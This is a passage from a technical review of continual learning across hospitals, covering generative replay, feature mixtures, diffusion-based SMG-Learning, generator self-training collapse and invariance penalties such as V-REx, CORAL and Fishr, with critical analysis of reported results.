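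## Generating stand-ins for earlier sites' images

Augmentation relies on the developer's guess about how other sites' images might look. Generative replay instead recreates earlier sites' data in artificial form. Before deleting hospital 1's images, the developer trains a generator on them, which is a model that produces new samples resembling its training data. During training at hospital 2, the developer mixes those samples with the real ones. With $m$ generated samples $\tilde{x}_j$ and their labels $\tilde{y}_j$, the loss at site B is

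$$\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i=1}^{n_B} L\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(h(\tilde{x}_j),\,\tilde{y}_j\big).$$

The developer can get the labels by training a separate generator for each class, or by asking the old model to label the samples.

If the generator were perfect, replaying its images alongside the new site's data would amount to joint training. Replay alone should therefore be about as good as joint training at preventing forgetting, but it would not remove a shortcut that works at every source site.

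### Generating features

A generator can produce images, or only the features that a network computes from them. Features are easier to imitate, because they are short lists of numbers. The method for tissue slides from Kumari, Reisenbüchler and colleagues generates features as follows:

1. A ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs turns each patch into features. Its weights stay frozen, since stored descriptions of the features would no longer fit if the network changed.
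2. After training at a site, the developer fits one Gaussian mixture to the features of its tumour patches and another to those of its healthy patches. A Gaussian mixture describes data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, $p(f) = \sum_k w_k\, N(f \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$, where cloud $k$ has weight $w_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. A standard criterion that penalises extra clouds chooses their number, up to ten.
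3. The developer deletes the patches and keeps the mixtures.
4. At later sites, the developer draws features from every stored mixture and trains the layers above the frozen network on them, together with real features from the current site.

The paper doesn't make clear how much storage the mixtures need. It says they need "only mean and variance", but its formula uses full covariances. With 2,048 features and ten mixture components for each of two classes, means and variances take about 0.3 MB per site. Full covariances take about 168 MB, more than the buffer of 5,000 Camelyon17 patches.

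Kumari, Reisenbüchler and colleagues tested the method on tumour detection across five tissue stains, across nine organs, and across four datasets that differ in stain, organ and hospital. These are the final models' average accuracies in per cent:

| Method | What it keeps | Stains | Organs | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Current weights | 71.72 | 79.41 | 66.92 |
| EWC | Weights and Fisher values | 77.56 | 81.00 | 66.41 |
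| Gaussian mixtures | Feature generators | 96.20 | 94.48 | 87.38 |
| Latent replay | Real features | 96.72 | 94.61 | 87.54 |
| Image replay | Real images | 96.80 | 96.22 | 90.01 |
| Joint training | All images | 98.04 | 95.46 | 86.73 |

The most informative comparison is with latent replay, which stores real features. Replacing those features with samples from the mixtures lowered the score by at most about half a point. The paper also reports that replay methods with a reduced buffer mostly did worse than the mixtures. But image replay with the reduced buffer had higher final accuracy than the mixtures on organs (95.50) and on the mixed datasets (89.07).

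Accuracy on new patients would probably be lower than reported, because patches from one slide could appear in both the training and the test data in every experiment except the organ one. Two of the five stains were also artificial, made by recolouring existing patches with an image generator.

*Domain-incremental White Blood Cell Classification with Privacy-aware Continual Learning* (Kumari, Bozorgpour and colleagues, 2025) replaces the mixtures with kernel density estimation. The method groups a site's features into ten clusters and keeps only the cluster centres. To generate a sample, it picks a centre and adds random noise. The old model labels these samples, which make up half of each training batch. The loss also includes a distillation term.

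The task was to distinguish three types of white blood cell in images from four centres, two of which supplied blood smears and two bone marrow. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over four training orders. RetCCL, CTransPath and UNI are encoders pretrained on pathology images.

| Frozen encoder | Plain fine-tuning | 40 stored real features | Gaussian mixtures | Kernel density with distillation | Joint training |
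|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2 | 75.7 | 80.6 | 77.9 | 87.9 |
| RetCCL | 67.8 | 81.4 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 91.4 |
| CTransPath | 68.6 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 89.6 | 92.1 |
| UNI | 80.3 | 86.3 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 92.8 |

The paper argues that kernel density estimation is more flexible because it doesn't assume Gaussian data. But on the two strongest encoders, its advantage seems to come from distillation. Without distillation, it scored 88.3 with CTransPath and 89.8 with UNI, almost the same as the mixtures. The encoder made a larger difference, since plain fine-tuning with UNI nearly matched the mixtures with ResNet-50.

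One of the bone-marrow datasets came from only six patients but has ten cluster centres. Some of these centres may therefore mostly describe a single patient, so they may not be harmless averages.

Neither study reports accuracy at an unseen site, although both had test sets for the sites still to come at each stage.

### One image generator for several sites

An image generator takes more computation to train and can memorise patients' images, but it doesn't require the developer to keep using a frozen encoder. A later developer could use its images to train a completely different network.

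*Generative appearance replay for continual unsupervised domain adaptation* (Chen, Thandiackal and colleagues, 2023) uses one generator for all sites. Its inputs are a random vector that determines the image's content and a site label that determines the image's appearance. When a new site is added, the developer trains a copy of the generator to draw the same content with the new site's appearance and to keep reproducing the old generator's images for earlier sites.

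This produces pairs of images with the same anatomy but different appearances. The outlining model learns to draw the same outline on the new version that the previous model drew on the first site's version, so only the first site needs expert labels.

Chen and colleagues trained a model to outline the optic disc in retinal photographs from Canon, Kowa and Nidek cameras in turn. Dice on the Nidek images rose from 44.6% for a model trained only on the Canon images to 65.2%, while Dice on the Canon images fell only from 95.5% to 94.6%. On heart MRI, with Philips, Siemens and Canon scanners in turn, Dice on the Canon scans rose from 58.3% to 67.2%. Joint training with labels from every site reached 90.5% on the Nidek photographs and 84.5% on the Canon MRI scans.

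The generator therefore seems to have preserved performance on the first site well over two later rounds. The gains on Nidek and Canon come from domain adaptation, since the model trained with unlabelled images from those sites, so they don't show how it would perform at a site that supplied no images.

A developer can also combine generated images with weight protection. *EWC-Guided Diffusion Replay for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning in Medical Imaging*, by Harit, Prew and colleagues, adds EWC to replay from an image generator. The combination reached an AUC of 0.851 on CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection, compared with 0.869 for joint training.

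### SMG-Learning

Xu, Wang and colleagues designed SMG-Learning (short for "synchronous memorizability and generalizability") to both reduce forgetting and improve accuracy at unseen sites. It combines an image generator with a change to the training loss.

The generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images in small steps and can then turn pure noise into a new image. For each site it learns a prompt, a set of numbers that makes the shared network generate images resembling that site's. The network also takes a segmentation mask, the outline of the organ, and generates an image to fit it, so the mask can serve as the image's label.

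Because the prompt and the mask are separate inputs, the developer can combine an outline from the current site with the prompt of an earlier one. This produces an image of a current patient's anatomy in the style of hospital A's scanner, and the developer doesn't have to store hospital A's masks. But the replay lacks hospital A's own anatomy. If its patients had larger prostates, or its experts drew outlines differently, current masks wouldn't reflect that. *Comprehensive Generative Replay for Task-Incremental Segmentation with Concurrent Appearance and Semantic Forgetting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) generates the image and the mask together, which avoids the problem in principle.

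The change to the loss comes from the method's forerunner by Zhang, Xue and colleagues. Let $g_B$ be the gradient of the loss on the current site's images and $g_R$ the gradient on the replayed images. If the inner product $g_B \cdot g_R$ is positive, a small step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. The first alignment term rewards a large inner product between these two gradients, which is meant to limit forgetting. For the second, the method pools all the images, splits them at random into two halves, and rewards agreement between the halves' gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$. This is meant to favour cues that work at every site. The full loss is

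$$L_B + L_R - \gamma\, g_B \cdot g_R \;+\; L_1 + L_2 - \beta\, g_1 \cdot g_2,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two terms.

Minimising this directly is slow, because the slope of an inner product of gradients involves second derivatives. A first-order expansion avoids them:

$$L_R(\theta - \gamma g_B) \approx L_R(\theta) - \gamma\, g_B \cdot g_R.$$

The right-hand side contains the replay loss and the first alignment term. So the method takes a trial step on the current site's images, computes the gradient of the replay loss at the resulting weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. It does the same with the two random halves. In Zhang, Xue and colleagues' tests, this took 3.31% as long as direct optimisation, with comparable accuracy.

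The invented tumour example shows what the trial step adds. Suppose both weights start at zero and the two halves are site A, where the scanner mark is right for 95% of images, and site D, where it is right for 50%. At the start, D's loss has no slope in the mark's weight $w_m$, so D's images would not change it. A trial step of size 1 on A's images moves the sign's weight to 0.30 and $w_m$ to 0.45. There, the slope of D's loss in $w_m$ is +0.11, so D's part of the update pushes $w_m$ down, which limits how much the model learns from A's images to rely on the mark.

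If site B, where the mark is right for 90% of images, replaces D, the slope is −0.26 and both halves increase reliance on the mark. Gradient alignment can therefore discourage a shortcut only if the shortcut's reliability varies between the source sites.

### What the diffusion model contributes

SMG-Learning scored highest at the unseen prostate site F. The table compares it with two versions that each lack one part and with three other methods from the same comparison.

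| Method | Dice at unseen site F (%) |
|---|---|
| SMG-Learning | 94.25 |
| Without the alignment of random halves | 86.51 |
| Without the diffusion model | 94.04 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 84.62 |
| BigAug | 90.17 |
| Joint training | 92.92 |

Removing the diffusion model lowered the score by only 0.21 points, to 94.04, but that run almost certainly used a replay buffer of real images in place of the generated ones. Both alignment terms need images from earlier sites, and the entry for this version cites Zhang, Xue and colleagues' method, which stores real images from two patients per earlier site.

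The diffusion model therefore lets the developer avoid keeping real images, which is valuable where the rules forbid storing them. However, generated images gave no clear gain in accuracy at the new site over keeping real images from two patients per hospital. Aligning random halves accounts for 7.74 points. Without this alignment, generated replay beat plain fine-tuning by only 1.9 points and did worse than BigAug, which needs no earlier images.

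The earlier paper's results cast doubt on the size of that effect. Zhang, Xue and colleagues used the same patients and training order as Xu, Wang and colleagues, but their full method scored 87.18 at site F, while the later paper reports 94.04 for what appears to be the same method. Even after training on site F itself, the earlier model reached only about 89.5. Other methods also scored higher in the later paper. FISH, for example, rose from 86.22 to 91.88, so the network, the data split or the training must have changed.

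In the earlier paper, adding the alignment of random halves to the other alignment term raised the score at site F from 85.83 to 86.46. This gain of 0.63 points is less than a tenth of the later paper's 7.74. With the order reversed and site A unseen, the gain was 2.49 points. Choosing the two stored patients to be typical of their site but unlike patients already in the buffer added another 0.72 points at F and 2.61 at A. Alignment probably helps, but the size of the 7.74-point gain may be specific to one set-up.

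On the heart scans, SMG-Learning scored 87.93 on the unseen Canon scanner. BigAug reached 87.59 there, so the advantage over simple augmentation nearly disappears.

### Why it beat joint training at site F

A model with limited access to earlier data could do better at site F than one trained jointly on all of it, because joint training minimises the average loss at the source sites and has no term that encourages agreement between sites. Joint training is therefore an upper bound only on what replay can recover. A fair comparison would be with joint training that uses the same alignment terms, which could show how much the limited access to data reduces accuracy.

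The order of training may also have helped. Sites D, E and F come from the same public challenge, and the model trained on D and E last. In joint training, sites A and B have the most influence because they have 30 patients each, compared with 13 at D and 12 at E. Training on D and E most recently could therefore have helped the model at site F, but this can't be the whole explanation, because plain fine-tuning followed the same order and scored 84.62.

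The 1.33-point lead could also be due to chance. Zhang, Xue and colleagues set aside a quarter of each site's patients for testing, which is three people at site F. If the later paper kept that split, the lead is weak evidence of a real difference. On the Canon scans, joint training was ahead by 1.21 points.

### When generators learn from their own output

A generator trained on each site in turn can also forget earlier sites. To prevent this, it needs samples from those sites during later training, but the only ones left are images it generated itself. Any errors in its images of hospital 1 then become part of the data used to train it on hospital 2.

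Even a well-chosen model loses detail when it is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. Suppose one feature at hospital 1 follows a bell curve with variance 1. The developer fits a bell curve to 50 samples by maximum likelihood, draws 50 new samples from the fitted curve, and repeats. On average, each round multiplies the variance by 49/50, so it falls to about 0.82 after ten rounds, and unusual patients gradually disappear from the replayed data.

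In *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025) measured this effect with a diffusion model and StyleGAN2, an older type of image generator. They trained each on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, then repeatedly retrained it on its own output. By a standard measure of image statistics, the generated images eventually differed from the original photographs as much as CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles do.

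The labels deteriorated faster than the images. At each stage, the researchers trained a classifier on the generated flowers and tested it on real ones. Within a few stages, its accuracy fell almost to the level of random guessing, about 1% with 102 classes.

The generators in this experiment received no real images after the first stage. Sequential training likewise provides no more real images from hospital 1 once it moves on, and real images from later hospitals can't correct errors about the first. In other respects the test is harder than a sequence of hospitals. Telling tumours from healthy tissue involves two classes instead of 102, and a sequence of five sites has at most four rounds of retraining.

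Kumari, Reisenbüchler and colleagues fit each mixture only once, to real features, so this kind of error can't build up. Using a separate mixture for each class also keeps the labels from drifting. Doing the same with image generators would require storing one for every site, at about 320 MB each for a model with 80 million weights. SMG-Learning's shared diffusion model is more exposed to this error if later sites change its weights, though the masks should help keep its labels accurate.

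### Telling synthetic images from real ones

Generated images can also introduce a shortcut. Zverev and colleagues examined a classifier trained with diffusion-based replay on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A simple linear model could use the classifier's features to tell real images from synthetic ones with at least 99.9% accuracy. The features therefore contained the difference, although this doesn't prove that the classifier used it.

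*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) shows how such a difference can mislead a classifier. The experiment divided CIFAR-100 into ten steps, each adding ten new classes. The classifier trained on real images of the new classes and only synthetic images of the old ones, which came from a public text-to-image model. It learned to associate real images with new classes, so it assigned real test images of old classes to classes from the newest step.

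Accuracy averaged over the ten steps was 33.27%, against 24.72% for plain fine-tuning and 70.45% for joint training. The classifier could still distinguish classes within one step, so it had retained their visual features. Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the newer Qwen-Image raised accuracy only from 32.65% to 33.27%.

The paper's correction starts by also generating synthetic images of the new classes. Since these classes then have both real and synthetic images, the developer can measure how the features of the two kinds differ and apply the result to the old classes. Subtracting each kind's average from its features raised accuracy to 41.02%. Also weakening the directions in which the two kinds differ most raised it to 67.69%, and adding a term that pulls both kinds towards the same class averages raised it to 69.73%. Removing those directions completely instead of weakening them reduced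 accuracy to 56.92%, so they also carried information about the classes.

The shortcut should be weaker when every site has the same classes, because both tumour and healthy patches then appear in real and synthetic form. It can return if the class proportions differ between the real and synthetic images. Suppose the generator imitates X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% are labelled as pneumonia, and the current site is the NIH, where 1.2% are. Being synthetic then adds 3.76 to the log-odds of pneumonia, more than the scanner mark added at site A in the invented example. Every X-ray at an unseen hospital is real, so the model would tend to miss pneumonia there. A developer with a generator for each class can avoid this by generating the classes in the current site's proportions.

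Even with equal proportions, a network could learn one rule for real images and another for synthetic ones. Replay would then do little for real patients at earlier or unseen sites. This apparently did little harm in SMG-Learning, since real and generated replay scored almost the same at site F. A developer can check for the problem by generating images in the current site's style and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on held-out real images from that site.

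## Learning features that hold across sites

Weight protection and replay are meant to preserve what joint training would have learned, including any shortcut that works at every source site. Invariance penalties instead compare the sites and discourage the model from using cues whose relation to the label differs between them, with the aim of learning a domain-invariant representation, in which each feature's relation to the label is the same at every site.

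A penalty can compare the model's errors, features, or gradients across sites. Researchers designed these penalties for joint training, and Janetzky and colleagues adapted five of them to sequential training.

### Comparing errors: V-REx

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced V-REx, which penalises differences between the sites' average losses, called risks. With $R_s(\theta)$ as the risk at site $s$, the developer minimises

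$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s=1}^{k} R_s(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_k(\theta)\big).$$

In the invented tumour example, the scanner mark is right for 95% of images at site A and 90% at site B, and the true sign for 80% at both. With the error rate as the loss, the two rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Error at A | Error at B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the mark | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.000625 |
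| Follow the true sign | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The objective is 0.075 + 0.000625λ for the mark rule and 0.20 for the sign rule, so the sign rule has the lower value once λ exceeds 200. The original formula sums the risks instead of averaging them, which doubles the threshold to 400. If the mark were right for 95% of images at both sites, both variances would be zero and no value of λ would give the sign rule the lower value.

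The penalty can also favour the wrong rule. Suppose site B's images are blurrier, so that the true sign is right for only 70% of them. The sign rule's errors are then 0.20 and 0.30, with a variance of 0.0025, four times that of the mark rule. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that V-REx performs poorly when some sites are noisier than others.

A network that can recognise the hospital could also bring the penalty to zero and still use the shortcut. It could follow the mark at both sites and make enough extra mistakes at A to raise its error there to 0.10, the same as at B. The variance would then be zero and the average error 0.10, giving a lower total loss than the sign rule at any λ. It is unclear whether real training finds such solutions, but Zech and colleagues' networks were able to tell hospitals apart.

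The main demonstration of V-REx closely resembles the tumour example. The task is to tell whether a coloured handwritten digit is below five. Colour gives the right answer for 80% of images at one training site and 90% at the other, but for only 10% at the test site. A model that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy. At the test site, ordinary joint training scored 17.1% and V-REx scored 68.7%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that some of its results on this task relied on tuning on the test set, which matters a great deal.

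### Comparing features: CORAL and MMD

CORAL compares the covariance of the features at different sites. For two sites, the penalty is

$$\|\mathrm{Cov}(Z_A) - \mathrm{Cov}(Z_B)\|_F^2,$$

where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ hold the features of each site's images, and the squared norm adds up the squared differences between matching entries. Janetzky and colleagues also compare the means. MMD compares the whole distribution of the features. In their version, it turns each feature vector into 128 new numbers by a fixed random formula and compares the averages of those numbers between sites.

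These penalties suit differences in appearance. If hospital 2 stains its slides darker than hospital 1, a feature that records darkness has a different mean at each hospital, so the penalties discourage it.

But neither penalty uses the labels. In the tumour example, the mark appears on half the images at each site, because half the images show tumours and the mark is equally reliable for both labels. A feature that records only the mark therefore has the same distribution at both sites, and its penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero for a feature that records only the true sign, so the choice between them depends on the classification loss, which is lower for the mark.

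Matching features across hospitals can remove a real sign of disease. In Zech and colleagues' data, pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. A feature that was 1 for every pneumonia case and 0 otherwise would have very different means at the two hospitals, so CORAL would penalise it.

### Comparing gradients: Fishr and AND-mask

Gradients depend on the labels as well as the images. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compute the gradient of the loss for each image separately and measure how much these gradients vary within a site. If $v_s$ holds the variance for each weight at site $s$, and $\bar{v}$ is the average over sites, the penalty is

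$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s=1}^{k}\|v_s - \bar{v}\|^2.$$

The gradient variance approximates the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives, which EWC also estimates. Matching it across sites therefore discourages solutions where changing a weight affects the loss much more at one hospital than at another. The method usually applies the penalty only to the classifier's weights to save computation.

Ramé and colleagues prove that the part of Fishr's penalty that comes from the classifier's bias (the constant added to its score) compares the sites' mean squared errors. In the tumour example, with outputs of 0 or 1, this part is 0.000625 for the mark rule and 0 for the sign rule, the same values as V-REx gives. Fishr can therefore detect this shortcut as well as V-REx can, and both miss it if the mark is equally reliable at every site.

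AND-mask changes the update instead of adding a penalty. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, compute each site's gradient and update a weight only if enough sites agree on whether it should rise or fall. If $g_{s,j}$ is the gradient for weight $j$ at site $s$, the method updates that weight only when

$$\Big|\sum_{s=1}^{k}\mathrm{sign}(g_{s,j})\Big| \ge \tau k.$$

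With four sites, a threshold of $\tau = 0.5$ requires at least three to agree, and $\tau = 1$ requires all four.

The method ignores the size of the gradients, which limits how well it works on sites A and B. When both weights start at zero, the slope for the mark's weight is −0.45 at A and −0.40 at B. Both slopes are negative, so the weight grows. Their signs differ only once the weight passes site B's best value, about 2.2, and by then it exceeds the 1.39 that suits the true sign. If site D, where the mark is right half the time, replaces B, the slope there is zero, so with $\tau = 1$ the mark's weight never grows and the model relies on the true sign.

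Matching gradient signs are also weak evidence when there are few sites. If a weight's gradients are pure noise, their signs still match half the time across two sites and one time in eight across four. According to Ramé and colleagues, AND-mask can also leave a model stuck where too few weights can change, and it performs poorly on real images. *SAND-mask* (2021) proposes a modified mask.

### When the site itself affects the label

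Invariance penalties assume that, given the right features, the hospital provides no further information about the label. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, point out that this assumption fails if hospitals use different criteria for the same diagnosis. Mount Sinai's looser pneumonia labels are an example. No image features can then make the hospital irrelevant to the label, and enforcing the penalty may remove useful features.

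Their alternative gives each hospital its own offset. For a two-class problem, the log-odds of disease are a shared score, which the network computes from the image, plus the offset $\gamma_s$ for hospital $s$. The method assumes that the offsets follow a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates its spread from the training hospitals. A hospital that diagnoses pneumonia readily gets a positive offset, so the shared score doesn't have to account for its extra cases. At a new hospital the offset is unknown, but under the model's assumptions the most likely label depends only on whether the shared score is positive.

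Slavutsky and Blei report that this method beats invariance methods across a range of difficult tasks. It fits all the training sites together, so a sequential version would need further work. It also addresses a different problem from the one caused by the scanner mark. In the tumour example, both sites would have an offset of zero, and the shared score would still follow the mark.

### Ordinary training is hard to beat

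*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether methods like these help when every method gets the same network and the same tuning effort. Its benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. The study trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary joint training with eight alternatives, including CORAL, MMD and IRM. IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is best at every site.

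The researchers chose each method's settings in three ways, which require different data. These are the average accuracies at unseen sites, in per cent:

| Data for choosing settings | Ordinary training | CORAL | MMD | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the source sites | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 | 66.0 |
| Each source site in turn, with training on the rest | 63.8 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
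| Labelled images from the target site | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 69.2 |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. They suspect that ordinary training did better than in earlier papers because they used a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. They don't conclude that the other methods can never help, and they suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test than their own mix of photographs, cartoons and digits.

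On the coloured digits, most of the benefit of a penalty disappears when the developer can't tune it on labelled images from the target. With such images, IRM reached 70.2%, against 58.5% for ordinary training. With held-out images from the source sites instead, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. V-REx scored 52.1% with source-site tuning, according to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. These averages use each of the three colour settings as the target in turn, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier 68.7%.

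Ramé and colleagues later responded to these results with *Fishr*, which they report was the only method in their comparison to beat ordinary training on all five of DomainBed's datasets of natural shifts. This is good evidence that a penalty can help when training on all sites together, but it doesn't show that the same penalty works when sites arrive one at a time.

### Keeping only summaries of earlier sites

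All of these penalties compare sites, which isn't possible when a model trains on one site at a time without keeping earlier data. At the first hospital there is only one risk, one set of features and one gradient, so no penalty applies and the model can learn a shortcut. Parascandolo and colleagues give the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with arrows its previous owner drew to show the best moves and the other with handwritten solutions. Someone with only one of these books can't tell from it that following the marks won't work elsewhere.

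Janetzky and colleagues first tried keeping only a summary of each earlier site. At the end of training on site $s'$, their method computes a summary $\Phi_{s'}$ and stores it. At a later site $s$, it computes the same quantity $\hat{\phi}_s$ on each batch of current images and penalises the average squared distance from the stored summaries:

$$P_s = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{s'=1}^{s-1}\|\hat{\phi}_s - \Phi_{s'}\|^2.$$

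The summary is a single number for V-REx, the average risk, and 128 numbers for MMD, or about half a kilobyte. CORAL stores the mean and covariance of the features, and Fishr stores one gradient variance for each classifier weight. AND-mask stores an average gradient for every weight, which takes as much space as the network itself. It compares the signs of these averages with those of the current gradient.

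The V-REx version shows why this isn't equivalent to the original penalty. After training at site A, the model relies on the mark, and the developer stores its risk of 0.05. At site B, the mark rule has a risk of 0.10, so its penalty is (0.10 − 0.05)² = 0.0025. The rule based on the true sign has a risk of 0.20, so its penalty is (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225. The mark rule therefore gets the lower penalty, and increasing λ widens the gap. The sign rule's risk at B should be compared with its own risk at A, but the stored 0.05 is the mark rule's risk, and the developer no longer has the images from A needed to measure the sign rule's.

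Stored features have a similar problem. The mean and covariance from hospital 1 describe the old network's features, and they stop matching those of the current network as its weights change. Gradients are close to zero at the end of training, so their signs may be mostly noise. That would explain why the AND-mask version failed completely.

The table shows how the summary-only versions performed at the unseen site on the two datasets most relevant to this report, and their average result across all six of the paper's datasets. The figures are accuracy in per cent for Camelyon17 and macro F1 × 100 for WM-811K, with standard errors over three runs.

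| Method | Camelyon17 | WM-811K | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.9 ± 2.1 | 82.8 ± 0.3 | 50.4 |
| V-REx, summaries only | 88.7 ± 1.5 | 84.0 ± 0.1 | 52.3 |
| Fishr, summaries only | 84.6 ± 5.5 | 83.8 ± 0.5 | 51.3 |
| CORAL, summaries only | 90.1 ± 0.7 | 83.6 ± 0.1 | 53.6 |
| MMD, summaries only | 90.7 ± 1.9 | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 51.5 |
| AND-mask, summaries only | 49.5 ± 1.0 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 19.0 |

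Janetzky and colleagues conclude that these versions offer only minimal benefits. That is a fair description of the average result, but the MMD version matched EWC on both Camelyon17 and WM-811K while storing about half a kilobyte per site, compared with EWC's 94 MB. The uncertainty on Camelyon17 is large, so more runs would be worthwhile before anyone dismisses the approach.

Another buffer-free method came about three years before that of Janetzky and colleagues, who describe their work as the first of its kind to their knowledge. In *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023) consider a shared model that is trained at several hospitals in turn and then used at another. Their method learns a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of a single value for each. At the next hospital, this distribution becomes the starting assumption, and the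 loss penalizes moving away from it. The method also requires, as IRM does, that small changes to the classifier would not reduce the current site's loss.

IRM could detect the shortcut in the tumour example if it had both sites' data, because the best weight for the mark is 2.94 at A and 2.20 at B, while the best weight for the sign is 1.39 at both. The sequential version can't measure the loss at A again, so it relies on the stored distribution for that information. Alesiani and colleagues argue that the penalty leads towards solutions that every site allows, because each new distribution can cover only weights that the previous one covered. But the usual distributions are bell curves, which cover every possible value, so this restriction rules out no weights. The penalty then works much like EWC's springs, which can preserve a shortcut as well as a real sign.

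The tests included digits and clothing pictures with misleading colours, and the reported results were comparable with or better than those of EWC and several other methods in most cases. This is encouraging for a method that keeps no images, but coloured digits are very different from tissue slides.

### Adding a replay buffer

The better-performing versions from Janetzky and colleagues restore the comparison between sites by storing real images. The buffer holds 5,000 samples for Camelyon17, WM-811K and two sets of corrupted photographs, and 1,000 for rotated digits and forest-cover data. Each sample keeps a label for its site. The loss at site $s$ has three parts:

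$$L_{\text{replay}} + \lambda\,P_{\text{replay}} + \beta\,L_{\text{align}}.$$

$L_{\text{replay}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on current and stored images together. $P_{\text{replay}}$ is the invariance penalty, which now compares all the sites under the same current weights. $L_{\text{align}}$ keeps the results on each earlier site's stored images close to a reference from the end of that site's training. The settings λ and β control the strength of the last two parts. Training then works as follows:

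1. At each step, the method draws a batch from the current site and a batch from the buffer for each earlier site.
2. It computes the classification loss on all the batches.
3. It computes each site's risk, feature statistics or gradients with the current weights, and penalises the differences between sites. (AND-mask removes conflicting updates instead.)
4. It compares each earlier site's batch with that site's stored reference and adds the alignment loss.
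5. It updates the weights. When training at the site ends, it stores a reference for that site too.

In the tumour example, stored images from A make it possible to calculate the risk of both rules at both sites. As in joint training, the variance in risk between sites is 0.000625 for the mark and 0 for the true sign, so the penalty favours the sign once λ exceeds 200.

For V-REx and AND-mask, the alignment loss amounts to distillation on the stored images, so a large β could preserve the shortcut that the penalty is meant to remove.

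### Accuracy by what each method keeps

The next table compares methods by what they keep from earlier sites. ER-ACE and A-GEM are existing replay methods with no invariance penalty. A-GEM adjusts updates that would increase the loss on the stored samples.

| Method | Keeps from earlier sites | Camelyon17 | WM-811K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Current weights | 86.9 ± 2.1 | 82.8 ± 0.3 |
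| EWC | Weights and Fisher values | 90.7 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 0.4 |
| MMD, summaries only | 128 numbers per site | 90.7 ± 1.9 | 84.3 ± 0.3 |
| A-GEM | Real samples | 91.0 ± 0.1 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| ER-ACE | Real samples | 90.3 ± 1.5 | 85.4 ± 0.4 |
| CORAL with buffer | Real samples and summaries | 91.7 ± 0.4 | 84.8 ± 0.6 |
| MMD with buffer | Real samples and summaries | 90.1 ± 0.5 | 85.5 ± 0.4 |
| Joint training | All images | 93.1 ± 0.8 | 91.3 ± 0.4 |

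On Camelyon17, the best buffer version, CORAL with a buffer, recovers 4.8 of the 6.2 points between plain fine-tuning and joint training. EWC, which keeps no images, recovers 3.8. With standard errors of 0.4 and 0.6 and only three runs, the one-point difference could easily be chance. EWC gives most of the benefit of joint training to a hospital group that is not allowed to keep patients' images.

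On WM-811K, MMD with a buffer beats EWC by 1.3 points, but ER-ACE does almost as well without any invariance penalty. The best sequential method is still 5.8 points behind joint training. If limited storage is the only reason a factory can't keep its earlier data, it would probably gain more by making room for all its wafer maps than by choosing among these penalties.

The joint-training figures come from URM, which has its own technique for making features more robust. Some of the gap may therefore be due to the different training method rather than the limits on keeping data.

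CORAL with a buffer averaged 64.7 across all six datasets, against 62.8 for ER-ACE. Nearly all of this lead comes from two datasets, rotated digits (72.8 against 67.5) and forest cover (45.2 against 37.7). CORAL was four points behind on TinyImageNetC, one set of corrupted photographs, so the paper's claim that its methods "consistently outperform" existing ones is too strong. Fishr, which had done well on DomainBed, averaged only 60.3 with a buffer.

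The training runs were also short. On Camelyon17, the model trained for 1,000 steps at each hospital with batches of at most 32 patches, so it used no more than 32,000 of the roughly 85,000 patches per hospital. Longer training might cause more forgetting and widen the differences between methods. The reported backward transfer can't show how much forgetting occurred, since it was positive even for plain fine-tuning.

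### Which parts of the method help

Janetzky and colleagues don't report the most informative ablation, which would remove only the invariance penalty. They argue that without the penalty there would be no statistics to align, and refer to ER-ACE as the nearest equivalent. But their formula would allow λ = 0 with β unchanged, because the stored references would still exist.

They did remove the alignment loss, on rotated digits and forest cover. These are accuracies at the unseen site, in per cent:

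| Penalty | Digits, without alignment | Digits, with alignment | Forest, without alignment | Forest, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 62.4 | 70.2 | 37.1 | 40.8 |
| Fishr | 74.7 | 68.6 | 37.5 | 27.0 |
| CORAL | 69.5 | 72.8 | 37.5 | 45.2 |
| MMD | 66.5 | 70.7 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| AND-mask | 70.8 | 71.4 | 34.2 | 43.7 |

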